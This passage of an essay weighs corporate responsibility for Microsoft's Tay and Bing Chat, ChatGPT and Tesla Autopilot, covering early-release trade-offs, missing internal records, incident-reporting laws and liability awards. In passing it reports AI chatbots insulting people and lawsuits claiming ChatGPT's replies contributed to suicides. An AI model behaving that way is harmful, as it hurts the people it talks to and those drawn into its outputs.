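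When bad news doesn't reach executives, it may be because they would rather not hear it. One way to tell is to look at what they do once they discover they missed it. If they would have acted on the information, we would expect them to make sure they get it next time. Microsoft acknowledged that it had missed some complaints about Sydney, but it has not published what it changed in how it handles them.

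This explanation doesn't fit Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot to certain roads, because the NTSB wrote to the company directly. It may fit the Key Largo crash, if no one at Tesla had looked at the driver's record of 23 strikeouts.

### When early release is reasonable

A company that expects some failures may still be right to release its product. Waiting deprives people of something useful, and some faults appear only in use. The Decoder criticizes Bing Chat's launch but grants that large AI models may benefit society only if people develop them together with society.

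The strength of this defense depends on how much harm each failure does. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an early release leads to ten failures before the developer learns how to prevent them, and that finding the same faults by further testing would cost $10 million. If each failure is an embarrassing message that does $100,000 of harm, the ten failures do $1 million of harm, and releasing early is the better choice. But the developer should do the testing first if each failure is a crash that kills one person, because the US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million, which puts the harm from ten deaths at $130 million.

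Bing Chat does fairly well by this standard. Most of its victims had an unpleasant conversation that they could end by closing the window, and Microsoft limited the problem within ten days. The defense is weaker for Tay, which publicly insulted people who had never chosen to talk to it, though Microsoft could at least delete the posts. But the families suing OpenAI say that ChatGPT's replies contributed to suicides, which no later fix can undo.

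Learning from mistakes is a much worse excuse for Autopilot, whose failures killed people, including some who were not in the Tesla. Musk defended Autopilot to shareholders in 2024 by saying that roughly 40,000 people a year die on American roads and that "as long as we're making that number smaller, we're doing the right thing". This is a serious argument, because if Autopilot prevents more deaths than it causes, delaying it also leads to deaths.

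But Musk's comparison of Autopilot with no Autopilot didn't address the NTSB's request, which was to limit the roads where Autopilot could be used. Tesla could have kept whatever benefits the system had on freeways while turning it off on roads with cross traffic.

The Chamber of Commerce points out that precautions can be dangerous too. A car that brakes automatically for hazards outside its lane may also brake for things that aren't there, and the car behind may hit it. That is a good reason to be cautious about automatic braking, but it doesn't apply to limiting which roads the system can be used on.

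### Missing evidence of motive

The records that could settle these questions are not public. Tay's stress tests would show whether anyone had tried to make the bot repeat abuse. Bing Chat's safety review from early 2023 might show whether the reviewers had seen complaints from India and whether anyone had suggested a cap on conversation length. For Autopilot, the most useful document would be an internal discussion of whether to limit the roads it could be used on. That document would support the plaintiffs if it compared lost sales with expected crashes, or Tesla if it estimated that more people would die with the limit than without it.

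The jury that found against Tesla could award punitive damages for either intentional misconduct or gross negligence, according to Hanson Bridgett. Intentional misconduct meant that Tesla actually knew its conduct was wrong and that injury was highly probable. Gross negligence included "conscious disregard or indifference" to people's safety. The award alone doesn't reveal which of these the jurors found, and neither finding would establish that money was the reason for Tesla's conduct.

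### Reporting duties and liability in 2026

Laws that require companies to report incidents make it harder for them to keep warnings private. NHTSA has required carmakers to report serious crashes involving Level 2 systems since 2021. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. It defines these mainly as catastrophic harm and as deaths or injuries caused by stolen or uncontrolled models, so Tay's posts and Bing Chat's insults would not qualify. In October 2026, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, urged governments to require independent assessments, and the company warned that AI faces fewer mandatory safeguards than milk (Ghosh (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Urges 'Emergency Brake' For AI Research*).

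Liability can make a developer bear more of the harm it causes, but only if victims win often enough or win enough money. A company that pays in one case out of five has the right incentive only if it pays five times the harm in that case. Tesla had won two California trials over Autopilot in 2023, and it turned down a $60 million settlement offer in the Benavides case, according to Fortune. The jury's award of $243 million is 5.7 times Tesla's share of the harm, which would give Tesla about the right incentive if it expected to pay in roughly one such case in six. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to cancel the award or limit punitive damages to three times the compensation (快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026)). That limit would reduce the total to four times Tesla's share.

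Tesla has settled pending cases faster since the verdict, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). One case, settled in September 2026, concerned a driver who died in 2023 when his Model S, with Autopilot on, hit a fire truck. Settlements make crashes more expensive for Tesla, but the terms of this one are confidential, and Tesla can pay victims without changing its cars. The Chamber of Commerce fears instead that large awards will act as an "innovation tax" and discourage companies from offering safety features at all. This could happen, because a carmaker pays for some of the people its system injures but collects nothing from strangers whose lives it saves. The risk is smaller when a company can avoid much of the liability by enforcing its own instructions, as with the road limit.
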